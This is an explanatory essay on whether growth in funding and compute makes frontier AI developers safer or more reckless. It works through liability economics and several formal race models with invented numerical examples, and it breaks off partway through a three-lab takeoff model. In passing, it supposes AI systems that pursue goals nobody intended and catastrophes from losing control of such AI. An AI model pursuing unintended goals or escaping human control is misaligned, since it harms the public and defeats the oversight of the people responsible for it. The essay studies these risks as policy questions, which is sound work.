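# Does greater scale and funding make AI developers safer or more reckless?

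## What the question asks, and how money could change a developer's caution

AI developers are the companies that train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind, build models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone break into a power grid or design a pathogen, and a badly trained model might pursue aims that nobody intended. Safety effort is the money, staff time and computing power that developers use to reduce these risks by testing models before release, monitoring them in use and researching how to make them behave as intended.

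Frontier developers have also grown very large very quickly, and people disagree about whether growth makes them more careful. One view is that a rich company will be more careful than a start-up with eight months of cash left, because it can afford safety work and has more to lose from a disaster. The opposite view is that developers mostly use money to move faster. A well-funded developer trains bigger models sooner, its rivals raise more money to keep up, and they all have less time for checking. If that is right, growth makes developers reckless, meaning that they impose risks on other people that they would refuse to take if they had to bear all the harm themselves.

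"Growth" here covers scale and funding. Scale is how large a developer is, measured by staff, revenue, market share or compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models). Funding is the money it can spend, from investors, lenders or its own profits. The two usually rise together, but a start-up can raise billions before it has a customer, and a very large company can owe more than it earns.

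### How fast the money has grown

The growth is easiest to see in compute, where much of the money goes. Josh You tracked Anthropic's spending in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* for Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Its spending has grown roughly fourfold a year, compared with about threefold for OpenAI, which started from a higher base.

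Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI has disclosed that its electrical capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because chips also improved over those two years, its computing power grew even faster, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 1.7 million.

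Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, then Anthropic's spending in its latest quarter was about four-fifths of that quarterly average. So the smaller company, which has presented itself as the more cautious one, has been scaling faster.

### Three ways to measure safety

Whether a growing developer has become safer depends on what one measures. Absolute safety effort is the total money, staff, compute or time the developer puts into preventing harm. Safety share is that effort as a fraction of everything the developer does. Harm done is the harm people actually suffer.

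Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year, including $100 million on safety, and later spends $6 billion a year, including $300 million on safety. Its safety budget has tripled, but safety's share of its spending has fallen from 10% to 5%. A press officer could accurately cite the first change and a critic the second. Now suppose the extra safety work halves the chance of a serious accident each time someone uses the product, but people use it six times as much. There would then be three times as many serious accidents.

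This can happen quickly. Spending rises sixfold in under sixteen months at Anthropic's rate of growth, and in about twenty at OpenAI's. A developer growing fourfold a year has to quadruple its safety effort every year to hold the share steady, which is hard if most of that effort is the work of experienced people. But even a small and shrinking share can pay for a great deal of work, because each percentage point is worth more as spending grows. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's projections, so one per cent was about $97 million. One per cent of its compute bill alone is now nearly $400 million a year.

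Whether the absolute amount or the share of spending on safety matters more probably depends on the kind of work. A research finding, such as a reliable way to detect when a model is lying, costs the same to discover whether the developer has a thousand customers or a billion, and other companies can use it too, so the absolute amount seems the better guide. For testing and monitoring, the share is more informative, because every new model and every new use needs checking, and a team that kept up with two releases a year may not keep up with ten. Both measures also depend on what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell, and the developer largely decides how to classify that work. Anthropic has begun to publish a snapshot of how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development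 inside frontier labs*, and says it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

Everyone ultimately cares about the harm developers do, and for ordinary accidents that harm is the best measure of their safety. It is nearly useless for measuring the risk of catastrophe, because a developer that ran a 1% risk of disaster every year would still have about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one.

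### Five ways that money could matter

The simplest way money could make a developer more cautious is by giving it spare resources. A company that can barely meet its payroll cuts whatever brings in no revenue this quarter, and safety research is an obvious candidate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists financial distress among the things that push companies away from the right level of care. Trout adds that AI developers tend to underinvest in safety research because they pay for it up front while much of the benefit goes to competitors. A larger developer can spread that fixed cost over more sales. Absolute safety effort should therefore rise as a company grows, most sharply when it goes from poor to comfortable, though the share of resources spent on safety may not. This also assumes that the resources are spare, and frontier developers may have none to spare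 despite enormous funding. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest labs plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits.

If courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, a company with more assets has more reason to prevent that harm. Companies also have reason to protect their reputations, because customers may leave. Trout thinks market pressure encourages caution tolerably well for small risks and for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, but poorly for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He also considers how an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, would damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer with half the market would bear much more of that damage than one with 5%, so growth should make developers more careful. But a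 company so important that its government would rescue it can expect somebody else to absorb part of the loss, an effect that Trout lists as "charity hazard".

Investors and lenders want their money back, usually with a good deal more. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports from the company's filing with the US securities regulator that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. In the third quarter of 2026 the company had revenue of $17 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier, and a net loss of $23.3 billion. Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing costs, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figure of under $10 billion for compute in the same quarter. Customers pay mostly for what they use, and many have no long-term contract. The company accepts in the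 filing that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations. For a developer in that position, delaying a new model by three months is expensive in a way that it is not for a small laboratory living on grants. This pressure should therefore make a developer less cautious as its commitments grow, even if nobody there has changed their mind about the risks.

Investors can also favour restraint. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline. Three weeks later, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to computing capacity from Amazon. Restraint in spending also doesn't guarantee caution about danger, since an investor who thinks a data centre is overpriced may still be happy for the model to ship early.

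Money can also affect caution through rivalry, because one developer's spending changes what the others do. Anthropic's deal with Amazon, which secures up to 5 gigawatts over ten years, came a week after OpenAI had written to investors presenting its compute as an advantage over Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Both companies were plainly selling investors on the same race, although the deal was hardly a reply to the letter, since a contract of that size takes more than a week to negotiate. They also bid against each other for chips, and Epoch AI names the two companies as the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the price of renting AI chips in the first months of 2026. Sometimes the money goes directly to a competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data-centre capacity belonging to xAI,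 Elon Musk's AI company, which was itself planning a large expansion. Rivalry should therefore make all developers speed up when one of them grows. The exception would be a developer so far ahead that it could slow down without being overtaken, and whether such a lead makes anyone safer is a question for formal models of races.

Public scrutiny is the last of the five. Large companies attract journalists, regulators and outside researchers, and a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose things it could previously keep private. Anthropic's spending commitments, for example, became known through such a filing. This attention should increase safety effort as a developer grows, especially visible effort, because a published test result impresses outsiders more than an engineer's quiet decision to wait another week. But large companies can also afford lawyers and lobbyists,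 and constant observation may make them more guarded about what they write down. The effect of scrutiny on harm is therefore less certain than its effect on visible safety work.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists have analyzed liability more exactly than the other channels, and their work supports either of the opposed views about growth, depending on how large the possible harm is. The key paper is *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. For that person, a $100,000 judgment is no worse than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything.

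In Shavell's model, a potential injurer chooses how much care to take. Let *x* be the cost of that care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the harm an accident causes. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as low as possible. But an injurer whose assets *y* are less than *L* can lose no more than *y*. If it is risk-neutral and the law makes it pay for any accident it causes (strict liability), it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, so it spends too little on care. Shavell proved that injurers with very low assets take no care, and that above some point care rises steadily with assets.

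In an invented example, a safeguard costs an AI developer $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $500 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. That reduces the expected harm by $2.5 billion, so society should want the safeguard. But a developer worth $20 billion can lose only $20 billion, so the safeguard is worth half a per cent of that, or $0.1 billion, to its owners, and they don't buy it. A developer worth $1 trillion would have to pay for the whole harm, so the safeguard is worth the full $2.5 billion to its owners, and they buy it. The decision changes when the developer is worth $200 billion, because half a per cent of its value then equals the cost of the safeguard.

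So far this is a strong argument that bigger is safer. If the harm rises to $50 trillion, a little under half of what the world produces in a year, the safeguard is worth $250 billion to society. But the trillion-dollar developer still has only $1 trillion to lose, so the safeguard is worth only $5 billion to it.

| Developer's value | Possible harm | Safeguard's worth to society | Safeguard's worth to the developer | Does it buy at $1 billion? |
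|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| $20 billion | $50 trillion | $250 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
| $1 trillion | $50 trillion | $250 billion | $5 billion | Yes, but it would refuse to pay more than $5 billion |

The large developer still buys this safeguard because it is cheap. It would turn down one costing $6 billion, or a delay that cost it $6 billion in sales, even though society would gain forty times as much. Its caution depends on the ratio of its value to the harm it could do. If a developer grows from $20 billion to $1 trillion while its models become capable enough to raise the possible harm from $500 billion to $50 trillion, the share of the harm it counts falls from 4% to 2%. It is then more judgment-proof relative to the danger, despite being fifty times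 richer.

The level of assets at which a company starts taking full care depends partly on the legal rule. Shavell showed that this level is lower under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so taking proper care removes its liability altogether. Under strict liability, taking care only makes an accident less likely. In the $500 billion example, if the law required the safeguard, adopting it would remove a 1% chance of losing everything, so a developer would adopt it at $100 billion in assets instead of $200 billion. That result requires courts to know what proper care is, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI.

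The model also assumes that the injurer cares only about its own wealth, whereas people who run AI companies presumably don't want to cause a catastrophe, which would harm them too. A company's stock-market value also overstates the money available to compensate victims. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, gives a value of around $2 trillion for Anthropic, but most of that rests on hopes of future profits, which a disaster would wipe out before any victim was paid. The owners would still bear that loss, so they would have an incentive to be careful even if victims went uncompensated. Debt could reduce compensation further, because if lenders have first claim on a company's data centres, less remains for the people it has harmed.

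One remedy is to allow only companies with a minimum level of assets to carry out the dangerous activity, which for AI would mean leaving it to the largest companies. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains that this keeps out some smaller parties whose activities would be worthwhile. The main alternative is compulsory insurance, which strengthens the incentive to take care when the insurer can see how careful its customer is and weakens it when the insurer can't. In the extreme case, a fully insured company whose insurer sees nothing has no financial reason to take any care. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wants mandatory insurance for AI developers, similar to that in the nuclear power industry, and his later article favours a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. Trout works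 for a company that insures AI, though the economic reasoning does not depend on it. Insuring against a $500 billion harm looks at least conceivable, but no insurer could pay out $50 trillion, so at that level the gap between private and public loss remains.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Even if the richest AI developers were also the most careful, money might not have made them so, because caution may attract money. Business customers may prefer a supplier whose models don't leak their data, some investors look for companies unlikely to end up in court, and researchers who worry about AI may choose to work where others share the worry.

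Outside scrutiny distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. Say a small developer has ten serious failures in a year and outsiders discover two of them, while a large one has eight and outsiders discover six. The large developer is safer, but its public record shows three times as many failures. A single company's reported incidents may also rise over time simply because more people are looking.

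Following one developer as it grows avoids some of this, but other things change along with its size. OpenAI's electrical capacity rose more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its models became far more capable and its competitors stronger. A rise in its safety effort over that period might reflect the extra money or the greater risks. Better evidence would come from cases where a company gained or lost money for reasons unrelated to safety, as when a jump in fuel prices cuts an airline's profits. Frontier AI has few such cases and few companies to study. Epoch AI counts five developers in the top tier for compute. Airlines and drug companies are much less similar to AI developers, but there are many more of them, and there are decades of records of their accidents and recalls.

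## Race models: when more resources lower the risk and when they raise it

There are few natural experiments in frontier AI, so much of the argument about money and caution relies on formal models of races, contests that reward finishing ahead of rivals. A race model starts with assumptions about what each developer wants and can do, and is used to work out what happens when they all respond sensibly to one another. The models are useful for tracing the effect of an extra billion dollars, though the resulting numbers aren't forecasts. In most of them, the effect depends on who receives the money and how many others are in the race.

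### Why a lead makes the front-runner safer

Most later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

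Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (for "enmity") is the harm it suffers from losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *D* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the most the runner-up can expect from overtaking is therefore just under *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. So it has no reason to overtake as long as

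*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in first place, which is *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and justify it in one sentence. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive this formula as a limiting case of a more general model, and add that the runner-up's safety is (1 − *e*) times the leader's.

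With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead is 0.2, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. A lead of 0.5 would allow complete safety. A larger lead makes an equally virtuous leader safer because it can take more precautions before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to overtake.

If money raises capability, it matters a great deal who gets the money:

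| Who gains capability | Lead afterwards | Front-runner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Leader gains 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Runner-up gains 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Both gain 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Runner-up gains 0.3 and takes the lead | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

Equal gains in capability for both teams change nothing, but equal sums of money may not produce equal gains. If each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of capability, doubling both budgets leaves the lead unchanged, but giving each team an extra billion dollars narrows it, because a billion is a larger share of the poorer team's budget. By this reasoning, Anthropic's rapid growth is worrying because it has narrowed the gap with OpenAI in spending on compute. However, a gap in spending is only a rough guide to a gap in capability, and other companies are also in the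 race.

### More teams, and knowing where they stand

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the overall chance of disaster when nobody has chosen the size of the lead. They let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with equal likelihood. A large μ means that talent matters more than cutting corners. Putting *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 into their formulas gives these results:

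| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two because the best of five usually has a closer rival. The average gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1), or about 0.17 with two teams and 0.08 with five. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough. Adding teams then slightly lowers the risk, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

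Risk in this model is always lowest when teams can't tell whether they are ahead or behind, since they then have little reason to gamble. Openness can be safer or riskier than secrecy, because the top two teams both cut corners if everyone knows they are close, but the leader can be careful if everyone knows it is far ahead.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who have states and military technology in mind, account for luck with a number *m* that they call decisiveness. If the two sides score *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))). When the scores are 0.1 apart, the higher scorer wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 10 and over 99% at *m* = 50. If *m* is low enough, cutting safety barely improves the odds of winning, so neither side does it. Risk generally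 rises with *m*. Openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. In the example they plot, the switch comes at about *m* = 6.

Their main historical example of rising decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government spent heavily. It later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The war also changed a good deal over those years, so the example illustrates the model but doesn't really test it. The point may well apply to AI, though. If a developer can forecast fairly accurately how much $10 billion of chips will improve its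 next model, its race is more decisive than a race that depends on a lucky idea, and the developer has more reason to spend the money on speed.

### The number of firms at which the effect of money reverses

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn presents the model that comes closest to addressing whether funding makes developers safer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

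In the model's first case, an industry divides a fixed total of resources among its firms. When more firms share that total, each devotes a larger fraction of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. If one of six firms speeds up, much of its improved chance of winning comes at the expense of the other five, and it doesn't take their loss into account. A single firm that owned all the resources would have no rivals, so it would lack this incentive to speed up.

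Growth gives each firm more resources instead of dividing the same amount among more firms. Extra resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner on average. They also change the conditional catastrophe risk, which is the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe given that somebody builds it. This risk falls if the number of firms is below a critical value and rises if it is above.

At the critical number of firms, a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. In an invented example, much simpler than the actual model, winning is worth $100 billion to a firm, a catastrophe costs every firm $50 billion whoever causes it, and the risk of catastrophe is 30%. With four evenly matched firms, each has a 17.5% chance of winning safely, worth $17.5 billion, and an expected loss of $15 billion from catastrophe, so it expects to gain $2.5 billion. With five firms, the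 chance of winning safely is 14%, and each expects to lose $1 billion. In the actual model, the risk also rises as firms enter, so payoffs fall faster than in this example.

All five firms would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that drops out while the other four continue still faces the risk of catastrophe and gives up its chance at the prize. If the risk stays at 30%, its expected loss is $15 billion if it leaves and $1 billion if it stays. In a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

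A likely reason the effect of money reverses at the same point is that richer firms finish sooner. At any moment, a firm can push to finish first or let the race run a little longer. The closer the finish, the more weight the firm gives to the gain or loss it expects from waiting. If it expects a gain, it has more to protect and less reason to hurry, so it puts more into safety. But a firm that expects a loss, because a rival may well cause a catastrophe, tries harder to finish first as that loss gets closer.

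It is hard to say which side of the critical number the real industry is on, since that depends on how much each company values the prize and fears the catastrophe. UChicago Harris suggests that the model helps explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster and call for regulation while investing billions in development. That behaviour fits a company that expects to lose from the race but to lose more by leaving it, and it fits equally well a company that expects to gain and is being honest about the risk.

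Being below the critical number isn't necessarily good for everyone else, either. The number depends on the payoff to the firm, and a firm can't lose more than it is worth, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again. So companies could expect to profit from a race even when society should expect to lose heavily from it. Extra money would then make each company's AGI safer but also make it arrive sooner, leaving the public less time to prepare.

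The claim that more firms mean more danger is also open to doubt, because one of the three researchers, Polborn, had earlier found nearly the opposite. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. Only the loosest developer's choice affects the risk, so a developer that is stricter than a rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. All developers therefore end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the developer that most wants to win.

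With *N* developers, the benefit of being slightly less careful about safety is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0 for one developer, 0.25 for two, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. It falls beyond two because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more competitors. So if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, two developers are the worst case, and each additional one makes the others less reckless.

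Polborn's earlier model leaves out timing and has no fixed pool of resources for newcomers to divide, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The 2026 result seems to fit frontier AI better, since the companies compete for scarce chips and care about timing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs. The disagreement still matters for policy because merging five companies into two would lower the risk in one of Polborn's models and raise it in the other, although one developer is safer than two in both.

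### Cheaper compute, and whom to subsidise

For an AI developer, a fall in the price of compute is much like an increase in funding. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study its effect in a model where each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

where *X*ₚ is the compute spent on performance, *B* is the developer's skill at using it, and β measures how quickly performance improves with compute. Safety is

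*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

where *X*ₛ is the compute spent on safety, and *A* and α play the same roles for safety as *B* and β do for performance. The last term allows for stronger systems being harder to make safe. The larger θ is, the faster the difficulty grows. Here *s* is the odds that a developer avoids disaster, so *s* = 9 means nine chances in ten. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance.

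When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes them safer if θ is less than α/β and more dangerous if it is greater. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster quadruples both kinds of spending, which doubles its performance. If θ = 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 93%. If θ = 1, the chance stays at 90%. If θ = 2, it falls to about 82%, even though the developer spends four times as much on safety and still devotes the same share of its budget to it.

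So equal gains to every developer can affect the risk, depending on whether safety gets harder faster than money can make up for it. There is little evidence on this. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments by Bai and colleagues (2022), in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates with size. That is mildly encouraging, but the experiments concerned how chatbots reply to people, and today's models can do far more damage than the chatbots of 2022.

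If only one developer gets cheaper compute, a small discount often makes disaster more likely, but a huge one makes it very unlikely. With a huge discount, rivals can hardly compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend freely on safety. This assumes it wants performance only to win. A developer that values a better model for its own sake might keep prioritising performance even without serious competition.

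A small discount can be harmful because rivals may give up safety to close the gap. In a separate summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen notes that a slight advantage for one developer can be worse than an even match. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies the opposite, since even a slight lead lets the front-runner take some precautions. But their model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so the losers' recklessness doesn't matter. In Jensen and colleagues' main case, any developer can cause one. That assumption seems more realistic, because frontier models can already do harm whether or not their makers are in first place. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that safety falls further when losers can also cause harm, because each side's precautions then remove only part of the danger.

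When one developer is better at turning compute into performance, and performance and safety conflict strongly, a modest subsidy should generally go to the stronger developer, because this reduces the competitive pressure on it. If the conflict is very strong, subsidising nobody is best in the case Jensen and colleagues plot. If the conflict is weak and any developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker one is better.

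In the model, funding the developer that cares most about safety is better only in some cases. It is better if that developer thinks safety is difficult, its rival thinks it is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two disagree only somewhat, it can be worse. Jensen and colleagues also consider developers that differ in how bad they expect a disaster to be, and under many conditions it is better to fund the less cautious one. This is because the reckless developer cuts corners when its cautious rival gets more money. If the reckless developer gets the money instead, it can relax, and the cautious one won't cut as many corners in response.

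That result is awkward for anyone who invests in a safety-minded company to make AI safer. However, Jensen and colleagues didn't prove that it always holds. They couldn't solve their equations exactly, so they tested many combinations of values by computer, and the answer depends on the combination. Jensen thinks conditional funding, such as a discount on compute for developers that pass a safety audit, would probably work better.

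### Does safety always cost speed?

All these models, except some versions of Jensen and colleagues', assume that a developer has to give up some speed or strength to be safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this assumption most plainly, treating AGI as both faster and easier to build without regard for safety. The assumption is clearly too simple for some kinds of safety. Few people would buy a fast self-driving car that kept crashing, for example. Jensen and colleagues therefore allow θ to be negative, which means that performance and safety improve together.

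It may therefore matter where a developer's money comes from. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, expects governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't judge what they are getting. It is also concerned about companies using powerful models internally, where governments would struggle to see the risks. A developer that grows by using its best unreleased model to build the next one is under much less pressure to be reliable than one that grows by selling to banks. But, as Trout argued, market pressure does little to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders, which are the kind the race models deal with.

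The models disagree more deeply about whether money can buy safety at all. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate whatever the companies do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also treats the rate of safety learning as given, though it suggests extending the model to let developers invest in safety. If safety depends mostly on the passage of time, funding mainly helps developers move faster than safety improves. If it depends on compute and skilled people, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume, funding can make AI safer. Safety presumably depends on both, since experiments need chips, but giving a company ten times the money doesn't let regulators learn ten times faster.

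### Does one winner take everything?

The other common assumption is that being first brings an enormous prize. A smaller prize would give developers less reason to cut corners. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racers may overestimate what they would gain, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race too.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms earn profits continuously instead of competing for a single prize, and each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the better model is ahead of what safety work can handle. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and either can happen in between. Under restraint, the leader pulls ahead to a certain distance and pauses until safety work or its rival catches up, while the follower races.

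This makes funding for the follower look much less dangerous than it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The risk depends only on the better of the two firms' AI models, so a follower that is catching up doesn't add to the risk until it takes the lead. But restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival can react. Frontier developers do keep some of their strongest models private.

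*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people played a simulated race, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development, with different limits on how large the personal risk could become. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. Players in a simple game differ greatly from companies with boards and lawyers, and races between real scientists, such as biologists competing to publish protein structures, are a better test. Still, the finding fits the case in Armstrong and colleagues' model where teams know only their own capability and the weak ones take risks with safety. It also complicates the advice to fund the leader, because a wider lead gives the follower more reason to take such risks.

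How much that matters may depend on how hostile the two sides are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard with only moderate hostility won't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier version of that work in which a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. By that result, a big lead would reduce the risk between two companies that could accept each other's success, but increase it between two governments that could not.

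### The case for consolidation, and who would hold the power

If crowded races are dangerous and well-funded firms are careful only when there are few of them, it seems to follow that developers should be fewer and richer. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can help in some circumstances, and Dziuda describes limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress. The limits would have to come first, because supporting a crowded industry would raise the risk.

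The main objection is that consolidation concentrates power. According to Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a handful of massive private companies are already developing AGI. Reducing their number to one or two would give a few executives, or whoever controlled them, extraordinary influence over everyone else. Race models mostly omit this risk. In these models, the outcome is a success if the winner's AI does what the winner wants, even if the winner wants something terrible.

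In Armstrong and colleagues' model, though, a merger can also raise *e*, the harm from losing, because rivals have more to fear from a more powerful winner. Suppose a merger leaves the front-runner with a lead of 0.2 but raises *e* from 0.5 to 0.8. The front-runner's safety then falls from 0.4 to 0.25. A national champion could have this effect abroad, because merging every American developer would leave Chinese ones in place and might frighten their government. It would also turn a race among many companies into one between two sides, which is the worst case in Polborn's 2025 model.

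Calls for a slowdown may also benefit the companies that make them. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slowing capability development so that safety work could catch up, and that the heads of other leading developers soon supported the idea. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits. Bueno de Mesquita points out that even a company without any public spirit might want common rules, because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that wanted to keep out competitors could make the same public statements.

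Some of the benefits of consolidation may be possible without it. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach leads its rivals to slow down too, and a cautious public project can have a similar effect. Both effects depend on rivals believing the promise, and a company's promise is hard to believe when its investors expect rapid growth. A rule binding several companies would relieve much of the same pressure to race and still leave customers and governments with alternatives, although regulators would have more companies to watch.

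## A race between three AI labs, worked through in numbers

How much a binding rule would slow a race depends on how much each company gains by arriving early. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three identical AI labs racing through a "takeoff period". This period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

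The two most important numbers are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, labs at full speed finish takeoff in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe along the way. Catastrophe here mainly means losing control of AI that pursues goals nobody intended. The model can show how the risk would change, given those figures, if there were more labs, a smaller prize or more safety work, but it can't show whether either figure is right.

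### How compute becomes speed and danger

At full speed, each lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research (training stronger models), 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for capability research doubles the speed of progress. Progress also speeds up as the models improve, because they do more of the research. A lab at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish.

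Some of the danger comes from having a powerful model in use, and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which reduces both:

danger per month = (danger of the current model + danger of each step forward × speed) × e^(−*S*)

With 5% of compute going to safety, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the total danger over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). An *H* of 1.39 gives the assumed 75% probability. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of the takeoff, which at full speed is the last three months.

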